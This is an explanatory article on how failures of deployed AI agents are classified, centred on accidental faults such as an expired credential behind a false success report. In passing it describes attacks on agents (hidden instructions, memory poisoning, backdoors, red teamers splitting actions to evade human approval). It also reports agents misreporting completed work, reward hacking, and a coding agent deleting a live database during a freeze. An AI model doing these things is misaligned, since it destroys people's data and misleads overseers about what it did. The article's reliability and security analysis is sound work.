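# Taxonomies of accidental failure modes in deployed AI agent systems

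## What a fault is, and where in an agent system it can arise

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools over several steps. It might search a mailbox, edit a spreadsheet, then run a program and act on the output. Many agent failures are accidental, meaning that no one intended them and no adversary triggered them. For example, a chip may flip a bit, a programmer may mishandle a date, or an administrator may forget to renew a password. A taxonomy of failure modes sorts failures into kinds, so that people can count them and work out who has to fix each one.

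Most of the vocabulary comes from dependable computing, the field that studies why computer systems fail and how to keep them running. Recent work on agents still takes its definitions from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 article by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues.

### The parts of an agent

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out at the start of *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that the model is only one part of a deployed agent. The model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text, including the text that names the next action. It runs on a model-serving service, which consists of the chips, the software that schedules requests, and the network interface through which customers send them. Another company often owns the whole service. The service can be slow or unavailable, and a content filter in front of the model can refuse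 a request.

The scaffolding is the code around the model that builds its inputs, parses its outputs, runs its tools and keeps its state. It combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the latest tool results into one input, then searches the model's reply for a tool to run. Many developers build on an agent framework, a reusable library of scaffolding, so a single defect there can appear in many agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a programming agent that fails to correct a bug because its scaffolding does not pass it all the error messages in the terminal.

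Memory is whatever persists between model calls, such as the running transcript, summaries of it, and notes on finished subtasks. An integrity check can confirm that a stored note is intact, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) observes that an intact note can still be wrong, because its correctness depends on its meaning and source.

Tools are the functions through which the agent acts: a browser, a command line, a database query. Many depend on a service run by someone else, such as a payment provider, that requires a credential. Such services impose rate limits, change their interfaces and go down. The host machine is the computer that runs the scaffolding, including its processor, disk, operating system and installed libraries. Finally, the human operator grants permissions, supplies credentials and reads the alerts. Avižienis and colleagues count omissions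 among human-made faults, so an operator can cause a fault by failing to act.

An agent system sometimes fails without any one part breaking, so a list of parts can mislead an investigator into looking for a broken one. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The model presents the procedure as current and a technician accepts it, which leads to the wrong repair, although no single component appears to have failed in isolation.

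### Fault, error, failure

Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. The qualifier "adjudged or hypothesized" matters because somebody has to judge where the cause lies, and two competent engineers may trace it back to different points.

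A fault does not always lead to a failure. It stays dormant, without causing an error, until some input or condition activates it. For example, a bug in the code that handles leap years has no effect in most years. Once an error occurs, it stays latent until something detects it, and it may never cause a failure if the program overwrites the bad value or a redundant component compensates for it.

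"Correct service" means doing what the system is for, which can differ from its written specification. This is awkward for agents because the specification may be one sentence that a user typed. Wang and colleagues address this by defining a task as $S = (G, I, A, B)$, where $G$ is a test of the outcome, $I$ the conditions that must hold, $A$ the set of authorised actions and $B$ the budget. A run completes its task if $G$ holds in the final state. It complies with policy only if every action also belongs to $A$ and the conditions in $I$ hold. An agent that stops and asks for help can end safely without satisfying $G$. Under this scheme, a malformed tool call that the agent notices and repairs is an error but not a failure. An unauthorised disclosure is a failure even if the final answer is good.

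The chain also repeats at every boundary between components, because one component's failure is an external fault for the component that depends on it. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and treats the failure of an MCP server as an external fault for the agent that called it. Whether something counts as a fault or a failure therefore depends on which component's service one is describing. An external fault can usually harm a system only if an internal fault allows it to. Avižienis and colleagues call this internal fault a vulnerability, a term they use for missing radiation shielding as well as for security holes.

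### One expired credential, followed to the end

In an invented example, a company's agent posts the day's supplier invoices to an online accounting service every evening, using an access token that expires after 90 days. The administrator who created the token set no reminder to renew it. The scaffolding also has a defect. When a tool call raises an exception, the code catches it, logs nothing, and returns an empty result to the model.

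For 90 days neither problem has any effect. On the 91st evening the accounting service rejects the call as unauthorised. The service is working correctly, since it is meant to reject stale credentials, but from the agent's side a tool has failed. The scaffolding discards the rejection and records an empty result. That record is the error, because the agent's state now doesn't distinguish a rejected call from a successful one that had no output. The model, with 14 invoices in its input and no error message from the tool, writes that it has posted all 14. The agent has now failed, because the wrong state has reached the user. If the scaffolding had checked the ledger for the 14 entries before the message went out, the mismatch would have exposed the error.

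No alarm sounded, so this is a silent failure, one that raises no error signal. (The 2004 article uses "unsignaled" for this and keeps "silent" for a system that delivers nothing at all, which trips up readers who move between the two literatures.)

Neither part of the case is unusual. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026), a study of open-source agent software, found that authentication-related request failures were strongly associated with token-refresh code that mishandles expiry. It also describes a database project whose code failed to report the errors from a deletion.

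A symptom is what an operator or developer observes when a fault takes effect. In this example, it might be a supplier's phone call nine days later. A root cause is the underlying condition whose removal would have prevented the fault. A reasonable root cause here is that nobody at the company had the job of renewing tokens, though one could also ask why the company ran an agent without assigning that job.

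Whether the event was also an incident depends on harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, wrote the definitions of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, "directly or indirectly", to harm of one of four kinds:

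- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to "property, communities or the environment"

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Perset and Aranda classify financial harm, and reputational harm to organisations, under property, so it is an incident if the company pays late fees. If the bookkeeper spots the gap the next morning and posts the invoices by hand, the same fault, error and failure count as a hazard, because hazards include near misses. The classification here depends on the bookkeeper's habits rather than on the agent.

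### Why one event collects several labels

A catalogue can file the invoice case in at least four ways, all of them accurate.

| What the catalogue sorts by | Label for the invoice case |
|---|---|
| Fault | Expired credential; exception handler that discards errors |
| Symptom | Task reported as done, no entries in the ledger |
| Root cause | No one responsible for renewing credentials |
| Harm | Financial loss |

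Counts become unreliable when a single list draws on several of these rows. If a taxonomy has "expired credential", "false report of success" and "financial loss" as sibling categories, the invoice case belongs in all three. Coders who must choose one will choose differently, and if they can choose several, the counts will add up to more than the number of events. Either way, a falling count for "expired credential" might mean that administrators have got better at renewing credentials, or only that coders have come to prefer another category.

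*A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* (Politano, 2026), a practitioner's essay on risk registers in financial institutions, assigns each incident exactly one primary event, even if it has several causes and impacts, so that nobody counts it twice. This rule is sensible for adding up losses, but the event categories are not naturally distinct, and Politano has to add tie-breakers for two pairs of them. For example, data that leaves the trust boundary counts as exfiltration, while data that reaches the wrong recipient inside it counts as leakage. Ezell and colleagues instead want to find remedies, and they let categories overlap. They may classify a badly specified reward signal under the system's design or its context, whichever helps identify a useful fix.

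Failures with the same symptom label can have very different underlying faults. Wang and colleagues took 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems from two public collections and traced each to the earliest fault that led to the failure. They also labelled each run's symptoms using MAST, an existing taxonomy of multi-agent failures. The 44 runs labelled "incorrect verification" had five kinds of origin: 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, 6 corrupted handoffs between agents, 4 misread observations and 2 defective task briefs. Every common label covered 4 to 11 combinations of where in the process the fault arose and what kind of state it corrupted. Symptoms also tended to appear long after the fault. In the 88 runs where they could measure the delay in steps, the fault typically entered about a fifth of the way through, and the median gap before the symptom was two thirds of the run's length.

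A language model, Claude, did all the tracing and labelling from a written protocol, and Wang and colleagues have no figure for agreement between human annotators. The exact split of 16, 16, 6, 4 and 2 could therefore easily change, but many labels would have to be wrong for there to be only one kind of origin instead of five.

### How researchers build a fault taxonomy

Researchers usually build a fault taxonomy in four stages: they collect reports, code a sample, group the codes and check agreement. Shah and colleagues, for example, report how many items they discarded at each step. They searched GitHub for active "AI agents" projects with over 1,000 stars and at least 30 issues, and found 82. Of these, 47 used Python, and 40 of those passed a manual check. Keyword and relevance filters left 19,947 closed issues and merged code changes. A language model then removed the items that did not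 describe bugs, leaving 13,602.

From these they drew a sample of 385, in proportion to the types of project. The number comes from the standard formula for estimating a proportion to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 384.2$$

A sample of 385 faults is adequate for the large categories but much weaker for the small ones. A category with 5 of those faults could plausibly make up anything from 0.4% to 3% of the whole, and a kind of fault that accounts for one report in a thousand has about a 68% chance of not appearing in the sample.

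Coding here means attaching short descriptive labels to each report. Two of the researchers labelled the sample in batches of 25, using labels such as "token-limit overflow", and met after each batch to settle disagreements. They then grouped related labels into subcategories, and the subcategories into broad dimensions that match the architecture of an agent. This approach, which derives categories from the data, is called grounded theory. Iannillo and colleagues instead started with six failure modes from dependability theory, such as "explicit error" and "delayed response", and had a language model sort 57,240 discussion threads into them.

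How researchers collect failures affects which faults appear in their taxonomy. Shah and colleagues treated user mistakes such as incorrect environment setup as noise, which is reasonable in a study of software bugs. But that rule would probably exclude the forgotten token in the invoice case and keep the faulty exception handler. Iannillo and colleagues warn that public issue threads over-represent failures that persist and that developers can reproduce.

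The last stage asks whether two people with the same rules assign the same labels. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people labelling at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two coders sort 100 reports into "bug" and "configuration error", and each uses each label half the time. Chance agreement is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. If they agree on 80 reports, kappa is $(0.8 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.6$. If each coder instead labels 90 of the 100 reports "bug", chance agreement rises to 0.82, and agreeing on 80 reports gives a kappa of about −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

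When two annotators for Shah and colleagues first judged which projects counted as agentic software, their agreement (kappa) was 0.32. After they reconciled their differences and refined the criteria, it reached 0.83 in a second round. The refined criteria surely helped, but the discussion presumably did too, so someone using only the written criteria might score lower. Iannillo and colleagues report agreement of 0.93 for failure mode and 0.80 for persistence (how long a failure lasts) between two senior researchers who labelled 117 threads independently. This is good evidence that people can apply the categories, but weaker evidence that the language model applied them correctly to the other 57,000 threads.

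Kappa also does not measure whether the categories are useful. Two coders who sort bug reports by whether the title contains a number will agree almost perfectly but learn nothing useful about the bugs. Kappa does not detect missing categories either, so Shah and colleagues also surveyed 145 practitioners. Most (83.8%) said the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered, but others pointed to gaps around semantic failures and coordination between agents.

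A gap of this kind turned up by accident in one of the collections that Wang and colleagues used. It includes 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent, the orchestrator, directs several others. Each run has a human label naming the agent responsible for the failure. A text search of the raw logs, which did not rely on the language model's annotations, showed that in 26 of the 58 runs the model provider's content filter had rejected a request from the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of those, the scaffolding then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. In 21 of the 25, the human label names an agent other than the orchestrator. Those agents may well have made mistakes earlier in the run, but a scheme in which labellers can only name an agent cannot record the role of the filter or the scaffolding, even when the labellers agree closely.

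## Accident and attack as categories

A company's invoice agent stopped posting when its token expired, then gave a false report. If a former employee with a grudge had revoked the token instead, the agent would have failed in the same way and given the same false report. The two cases differ only in whether someone intended the failure, yet a catalogue of attacks would include the second and usually leave out the first.

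### Intent among the attributes of a fault

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, each with two values. The table applies them to three faults that could affect an agent: the exception handler that discards errors, a bit that a cosmic ray flips in the host machine's memory, and an instruction that an attacker hides in a web page for the agent to read.

| Viewpoint | Exception handler | Flipped bit | Hidden instruction |
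|---|---|---|---|
| Arises in development or operation | Development | Operation | Operation |
| Inside or outside the system | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| Natural or human-made | Human-made | Natural | Human-made |
| Hardware or software | Software | Hardware | Software |
| Malicious or nonmalicious | Nonmalicious | Does not apply | Malicious |
| Deliberate or nondeliberate | Could be either | Does not apply | Does not apply |
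| Accident or incompetence | Could be either | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Permanent or transient | Permanent | Transient | Transient, unless the agent stores it |

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints with two values each. This would allow 256 combinations, but they consider only 31 likely. Many of the others make no sense, because a fault caused by a cosmic ray, for example, has no objective. The taxonomy also doesn't classify malicious faults by intent or competence.

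Avižienis and colleagues classify faults by malice and by intent separately. A fault is malicious if someone introduced it to cause harm, and deliberate if someone intended the action that turned out to be wrong. The author of the exception handler may well have meant to swallow errors, so that one failed call wouldn't stop the whole evening's run. According to Avižienis and colleagues, deliberate but nonmalicious development faults generally come from trade-offs over performance, ease of use or cost, and people often recognise them as faults only after a failure. An operator who knowingly breaks a procedure to get through an unforeseen situation can also cause a deliberate, nonmalicious fault. Calling attacks "intentional" and accidents "unintentional" is therefore misleading, because many accidents begin with a deliberate action.

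A single failure can also involve both accidental and malicious faults. The external fault may be malicious, and so may the vulnerability that lets it do damage.

| | Nonmalicious event outside | Malicious event outside |
|---|---|---|
| **Nonmalicious weakness inside** | A token expires and the exception handler hides the rejection | A web page instructs an agent that has more permissions than it needs |
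| **Malicious weakness inside** | A customer's ordinary request sets off a backdoor in a plugin | The author of the backdoor sets it off |

Only the expired token is an accidental failure. The customer's request is the easiest case to misclassify. It triggers a backdoor that somebody planted in advance, so the failure is an attack, even though the customer is innocent and no attacker need be connected to the system at the time. An investigator who looks only at the last event before the failure will call it an accident.

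### Narrower meanings of "accidental"

Several well-known schemes use "accidental" in a narrower sense. Avižienis and colleagues divide nonmalicious human-made faults into accidental faults and incompetence faults, which people cause when they lack the skill for a job they have taken on. Whole organisations can also be incompetent in this sense. The paper's example is a failed replacement for the American air traffic control system, which wasted $1.5 billion. Avižienis and colleagues expect that a board of inquiry or a court will often have to decide whether incompetence was involved, so an on-call engineer cannot make this distinction from a log.

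Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, use a four-level scale. A failure is accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and negligent if nobody foresaw it but someone could have. It is intentional if somebody caused it deliberately but without malice, such as when Uber displayed customers' locations and identities on a screen at a launch party. It is malicious if somebody started it to do harm. Scott and Yampolskiy rate preventability separately, from trivially preventable to unpreventable.

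On this scale the forgotten token is a negligent failure, since anyone could have foreseen that a 90-day token would stop working after 90 days. But the scale has no obvious level for a manager who foresaw the expiry and decided that a reminder wasn't worth the trouble. Because the manager foresaw it, the failure isn't negligent by this definition, but it would be odd to call it deliberate. Scott and Yampolskiy admit that some subjectivity in these ratings is unavoidable. They label the 2010 "Flash Crash", in which automated trading briefly took about 9% off the Dow Jones index, as both accidental and malicious.

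The narrowest meaning is probably the most influential, because it comes from NIST, the American standards agency. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30 Rev. 1, 2012) divides threat sources into four types. The middle column below gives their descriptions from *Threat Source and Event Identification*, a summary by the compliance vendor The Art of Service. The examples from agent systems are invented.

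| Threat source | What it covers | Example in an agent system |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Individuals, groups, organisations and states, described by their capability, intent and targeting | An attacker hides an instruction in an email |
| Accidental | Errors by ordinary or privileged users | An administrator grants the agent the wrong permission |
| Structural | Failures of IT equipment, environmental controls and software | A memory chip flips a bit, or the scaffolding has a bug |
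| Environmental | Natural disasters and infrastructure outages | A flood closes the data centre |

NIST therefore classes a software bug as "structural", even though it is unintentional. A wrong setting is "accidental". Rolling Thunder Security gives misconfigured firewall rules as an example. A search for accidental threats in a NIST-style risk register will find configuration errors but miss hardware faults and bugs, which also happen without an attacker. In the invoice case, the expired token and the faulty exception handler fall into different categories.

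### Two taxonomies from before agents

*A Taxonomy of Operational Cyber Security Risks* (Cebula and Young, 2010), written for the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, uses a definition of operational risk that derives from banking regulation. It divides risks into four classes: actions of people, systems and technology failures, failed internal processes, and external events. Intent appears only at the next level, where the taxonomy divides "actions of people" into inadvertent actions, deliberate actions and inaction. Deliberate actions are those intended to cause harm, such as fraud, sabotage, theft or vandalism.

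This arrangement lets an analyst file a software failure under "software" before anyone knows who or what caused it. Cebula and Young point out that a software failure due to improper security settings could have either an inadvertent or a deliberate human action behind it. However, one event can fall into several classes. The invoice case involves inaction by a person, poor coding practice, and a process without defined roles and responsibilities. Cebula and Young accept this overlap and say that risks in one class can trigger risks in another. That works for identifying risks but doesn't help an analyst count events.

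Nine years later, Microsoft's *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* divided failures first by intent. Intentional failures involve an adversary who tries to subvert the system. Unintentional failures are those in which a machine-learning system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". Microsoft said it covered both kinds together to give developers, security incident responders, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary. As examples of intentional failures, Boing Boing (2019) lists small changes to an input that produce a wildly wrong classification, and backdoors that attackers activate with a specific trigger. Its unintentional examples include reward hacking, in which a system trained by trial and error finds a way to game its measure of success.

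"Formally correct but completely unsafe" describes reward hacking well, but not a corrupted calculation, a crashed server or an expired token, because in those cases the system hasn't produced a formally correct outcome. The unintentional half of this taxonomy therefore covers undesirable behaviour by a model that is running properly, and most accidental faults in an agent system fall outside both halves. Pai (2019) raised another problem in *Failure Modes in ML*, a message to a system-safety mailing list. Some of the taxonomy's entries were failure modes of machine-learning components, while others concerned the process of developing those components and were potential causes of the failure modes. Pai asked whether it was common to combine the two.

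### What threat taxonomies for agents contain

Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* (April 2025) separates safety failures from security failures by their consequences, not by whether the cause was an accident or an attack. A security failure causes a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity. A safety failure affects the responsible use of AI and often harms users or society, for example when a system gives some users worse service than others without instructions to do so. On a literal reading, a power cut that takes an agent offline is a security failure because the agent is no longer available.

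Microsoft probably did not have accidents such as power cuts in mind when it compiled its list of failure modes. The list was based on the work of its AI Red Team, which simulates attacks on the company's own agents. The team then refined the list with colleagues and outside practitioners. Red teaming is a good way to find weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, but testers have no reason to wait 90 days for a token to expire, so they are likely to miss failures of that kind.

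Microsoft's June 2026 revision, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, focuses even more on attacks. It adds seven failure modes based on a year of red teaming, and six of them presuppose an adversary or a component that an adversary has compromised. The last column of the table gives an invented accident with a similar effect.

| New failure mode | What happens | A similar accident |
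|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A compromised plugin, tool or prompt template carries instructions that change the agent's behaviour | A maintainer rewrites a tool description badly |
| Goal hijacking | Adversarial instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's goal | An ambiguous sentence in a document sends the agent after the wrong goal |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or false permissions | A bug attaches the wrong role to an agent's messages |
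| Computer-use visual attack | Hidden text or images on a screen carry instructions | A cookie banner covers the button that the agent needs |
| Session context contamination | An adversary plants data early in a session that biases later steps | The agent misreads an early result and builds on it |
| MCP and plugin abuse | A malicious tool server overrides the behaviour of trusted ones | Two servers offer tools with the same name and the wrong one runs |
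| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, the structure of its prompt or its approval logic | A curious user asks, and the agent answers |

Capability disclosure is the exception because it can happen in response to a direct request. Even then, Microsoft is concerned that the details help someone plan an attack later.

Almost every mode can also occur by accident, but the accidental version often needs a different remedy. For supply chains, Microsoft recommends verifying each plugin's signature and origin, pinning its version, and monitoring tool definitions for changes. A signature check won't catch a maintainer's bad rewrite, which carries a valid signature. Version pinning and change monitoring would help with both attacks and accidents.

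OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software security risks, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, used the ten entries to label real events, and for this they had to write down the minimum evidence that each entry requires. Some of their rules clearly require an attacker. "Agent Goal Hijack" applies only when content supplied by an attacker redirects the agent, and "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities" needs a component that is hostile, compromised or tampered with. But at least six of the ten rules can apply with no attacker at all:

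- Tool misuse: the agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely within its granted privileges.
- Unexpected code execution: code runs through a path that should not have been executable.
- Memory and context poisoning: corrupted stored context affects later reasoning or actions.
- Cascading failures: a fault spreads beyond its origin.
- Human-agent trust exploitation: a person relies too much on deceptive or incorrect output and acts on it.
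- Rogue agents: an agent behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorised scope.

OWASP's fuller descriptions may assume an attacker more often than these rules do. Still, Kumar and colleagues found at least one label for each of the 451 events they considered within the list's scope. Labels from a security list can therefore describe accidents, but they may mislead readers. A manager who sees "memory poisoning" in a report, for example, could reasonably assume that someone had attacked the system.

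### Different units, different blind spots

Security researchers describe an event by the attacker's route. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and labelled each threat by the part of the system it affects, the boundary through which hostile information or authority enters or spreads, the security property it violates, and the agent architecture in which researchers have tested it. Shah and colleagues instead started from bug reports and grouped faults to match the architecture of an agent, so the two approaches require different facts about the same event.

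| | Catalogue of attacks | Catalogue of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Attacker's goal, technique or point of entry | Component, symptom or root cause |
| Typical entry | Tool description poisoning | Tool interface changed without notice |
| Usual evidence | Red-team exercises and vulnerability reports | Bug reports, logs and outage reviews |
| Natural next step | Close the point of entry | Repair the component or remove the cause |

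Combining several attack catalogues doesn't produce a catalogue of faults. A full disk, for example, can stop an agent from saving its state, but it involves no hostile input, crossed boundary or technique, so most fields in its entry would be empty. Baek and colleagues searched for papers that combined a term for agents with a word such as "security", "attack" or "vulnerability", which suited their purpose but would have missed most work on accidental faults. Conversely, a bug report may describe a missing permission check without mentioning that an outsider could exploit it.

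### Accidents in the Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry includes both accidents and attacks, which makes it one of the few places to compare them. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, vulnerability advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records from 2022 to 5 September 2026. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation. They set aside another 52 leads for which they could not retrieve a source.

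They count harm as realised only if a real party suffered a real consequence. A demonstration against a live product doesn't count by itself.

| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

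Of the 487 events, 395 were not accidents, but most of those were weaknesses that somebody reported or demonstrated without a hostile attack. The sensible comparison is therefore between the 92 accidents and the 110 attacks or attempts. The 95% harm figure for accidents does not show that accidents nearly always do harm, because near misses rarely make the news. Vulnerabilities are reported differently, since a researcher can publish one that has hurt nobody.

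The figure of 92 also overstates how many records the Agent Incident Registry has on language-model agents. Adding up the cells of its breakdown by autonomy gives only 38 no-adversary records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 34 of them with realised harm. One is the Replit coding agent that reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze. In another 44, the acting system was not generative. These are almost certainly the registry's records on physical machines under other kinds of automated control, since there are also 44 of those. In the remaining 10, the agent did not carry out the harmful action itself.

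The 38 accident records are 11% of the 336 in which a generative system acted, but they account for 34 of the 81 cases of realised harm in that group, or 42%. Attacks in the wild account for another 44. Among publicly known cases in which a generative system acted and harm resulted, accidents and attacks are therefore comparable in number.

Kumar and colleagues sampled disclosures rather than deployed agents, and they say that their counts cannot estimate how often agents fail. A single security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm, and leaving it out raises the share with harm from 24% to 31%. One curator assigned or settled the initial labels, and a second person could see those labels while checking them, so there is no measure of inter-rater agreement (kappa) for the distinction between accident and attack. Companies can also keep an internal accident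 quiet more easily than a flaw found by an outside researcher, so accidents are probably under-represented, although the data can't show by how much.

Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. If that influenced what they collected, it seems more likely to have added attacks than accidents. But the company could also benefit from a finding that existing tests have gaps, and they report such a finding next.

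Kumar and colleagues compared the records in the Agent Incident Registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark that tests whether agents obey instructions hidden in the results of their tools. InjecAgent combines 17 user tools with 62 attacker cases to make 1,054 test cases. All of them depend on an attacker's instruction, and they correspond to only three of the registry's twelve kinds of system surface: enterprise assistants, browser agents and coding agents. Because InjecAgent was designed to test injected instructions, a good score does not measure how prone an agent is to accidents. An agent could pass every case and still delete the wrong directory during ordinary use. Kumar and colleagues audited no other benchmark in this way. To test for accidents, they suggest varying the workload, the system's state, its permissions and its recovery from errors, with no hostile content.

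### Whether intent should come first

The case for dividing failures by intent before anything else rests on four premises:

1. An attacker can study a defence and change tactics. A failing disk cannot.
2. Past frequencies are a good guide to the future only while the process behind them stays much the same, so they predict disk failures better than attacks.
3. Many defences against accidents depend on faults being random or independent, and an attacker can make sure that they are neither.
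4. To manage a risk, people need to know how likely it is and which defences work, and both depend on whether there is an adversary.

The third premise has a simple mathematical side. Suppose an agent reads exchange rates from two services, each wrong on 1% of days, and stops if they disagree. If the errors are independent, the probability that both are wrong on the same day is

$$P(A \cap B) = P(A)\,P(B) = 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

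or one day in 10,000. An attacker who wants the agent to use a false rate will try to corrupt both services on the same day and in the same way. The probability that both are wrong is then close to the probability that the attack succeeds, and the multiplication no longer applies. Checksums have the same limitation. A 32-bit checksum misses random corruption only about once in four billion times, but someone who alters a message on purpose can simply calculate a new checksum to match. Stopping that person takes a signature made with a secret key.

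Some evidence suggests that attackers of agents adapt. Microsoft describes red teamers who got past human approval through a series of small steps, none of which clearly called for review although the combined result did. A random fault would be unlikely to produce such a sequence. It is less clear how much adaptation weakens a given defence, because few studies have tested defences against adaptive attackers, according to Baek and colleagues.

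The second premise is weaker for agents than for disks. Once a provider replaces a model or a developer updates a framework, last year's accident figures may describe a system that no longer exists. Accidental faults also aren't always independent, since two agents that check each other's work may run on the same model and make the same mistake. Risk managers estimate both kinds of likelihood anyway. NIST treats risk as typically a function of an event's likelihood and the harm it would do. Launius (2020), in *Evaluation of Comprehensive Taxonomies for Information Technology Threats*, argues that an assessment has to merge adversarial and non-adversarial threats so that an organisation's leaders can see the overall level of risk.

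Even if all four premises are true, they show only that intent matters, not that it has to come first. There are two good reasons to put it later.

Intent is often unknown when somebody detects a failure. A trace records model calls, tool calls and errors, but not motives. An operator who sees a strange value in a tool result may need days to find out whether a person put it there, and has to respond in the meantime. If the top level of a taxonomy separates attacks from accidents, the operator has to guess or leave the event unclassified. The guess may then determine which team investigates, and a security team and a reliability team will look for different things.

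The same weakness can allow both accidents and attacks. An agent with permission to delete a database can delete it because it follows a hidden instruction or because it misunderstands its task, and removing the permission prevents both. A taxonomy that first divides failures by intent would list this weakness twice, possibly with two owners who each assume the other will fix it.

The main disagreement is over how far a shared weakness implies a shared remedy. The same remedy works for accidents and attacks if it removes the weakness, as with the deletion permission, but not if it only makes an unlucky combination of events rarer, as with the checksum and the second exchange-rate service. Someone choosing defences therefore needs to consider intent early, while someone responding to an alert often can't. A taxonomy built as a single tree has to favour one of these users, but a catalogue that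 records intent in a separate field, with "unknown" as a permitted value, can work for both.

### AgentDoG's separate axes

*AgentDoG* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory about a model that monitors agents for unsafe behaviour, similarly replaces the single list with three axes: where the risk comes from, how it shows in the agent's behaviour, and what real-world harm it does. The paper objects to lists that place prompt injection beside unauthorised access, because only the first is a source of risk. It also objects to treating safety and security as parallel categories, because this produces overlapping labels.

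The objection is sound, although the paper shows that the categories are hard to apply consistently. Its introduction describes unauthorised access as a harm, while its taxonomy section describes it as a way risk appears in behaviour. Separate axes reduce overlap, but someone still has to decide which axis a term belongs to.

*AgentDoG* has no separate axis for intent but covers it within the source axis, which has eight subcategories. Six mainly describe hostile or compromised inputs and tools, such as malicious user instructions and corrupted tool feedback. The other two are unreliable information, which can mislead an agent "even in the absence of adversarial intent", and internal failures of the agent or its model.

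The invoice case is hard to place on this axis. The accounting service worked correctly, its information was accurate, and the model reasoned from an empty result that the scaffolding had given it. "Internal failures" is the closest fit, but the paper describes that category in terms of hallucination, flawed reasoning and poor choice of tools, and does not mention code that discards an error. The case fits the other two axes well, because the agent gave inaccurate information and the harm was financial. The structure would therefore suit accidental faults if the source axis had entries for scaffolding, settings, hardware and outside services.

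### Stale memory and poisoned memory

Suppose that the invoice agent keeps a note of each supplier's bank account and pays a supplier into the wrong one. There are at least three ways in which the note could be wrong:

- The supplier changed banks in March and nobody updated the note.
- A clerk at the supplier mistyped the new account number in an email, and the agent stored it.
- A fraudster sent an email with a false account number, and the agent stored it.

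An outdated number, a clerk's typo and a fraudster's email can produce the same symptom and the same immediate loss, and all three pass an integrity check. The typo and the fraud also both arrive by email from outside, so a rule that treats every such email as a potential attack will catch some honest errors too. On *AgentDoG*'s axes, the outdated and mistyped numbers count as unreliable information. The fraudster's email counts as indirect prompt injection only if it contains an instruction to the agent. If it only states a false number, it probably also counts as unreliable information, even though the sender meant to steal the money.

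Defences against poisoning help only partly with staleness. Microsoft recommends external validation of all memory updates, limits on which components can reach the memory, and control over the format of stored items. Validation might stop the fraudster and the clerk, but it wouldn't stop the outdated note, because that note was correct when the agent stored it. An expiry date would help, as would a rule that the agent confirms the account with the supplier, through a contact it already trusts, before paying. Confirming the account works in all three cases because it tests whether the note is true now, however it became false.

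Intent matters again after the discovery. If the note was outdated, the company corrects the number and perhaps checks other old notes. After a fraud, it also has to find everything else the same sender placed in the agent's memory and assume the sender will try again with a different message. A record of when each note arrived and who supplied it would help separate an old but genuine number from a new one. It would be less help in distinguishing the clerk from the fraudster if the fraudster wrote from the clerk's account.

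### Overload and denial of service

The second pair of cases is about quantity. Suppose a company's agents normally make 40 calls per second to an internal search tool that can handle 50. A brief network problem causes every call to time out. The scaffolding retries each failed call up to three times, so the load can rise to 160 calls per second. When the network recovers, the tool can handle 50 again, but 160 are arriving, so most calls still time out and cause more retries. The overload continues after the network problem ends, even though nobody has attacked the system.

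An attacker who sends 120 extra calls per second produces the same total. In both cases the tool receives more calls than it can handle, and the operator sees delays and errors increase. Cebula and Young's element "capacity" suits this stage well, since they define it as the inability to handle a given load or volume of information, whoever sends it. In either case, the operator can start by limiting the number of calls each client may make.

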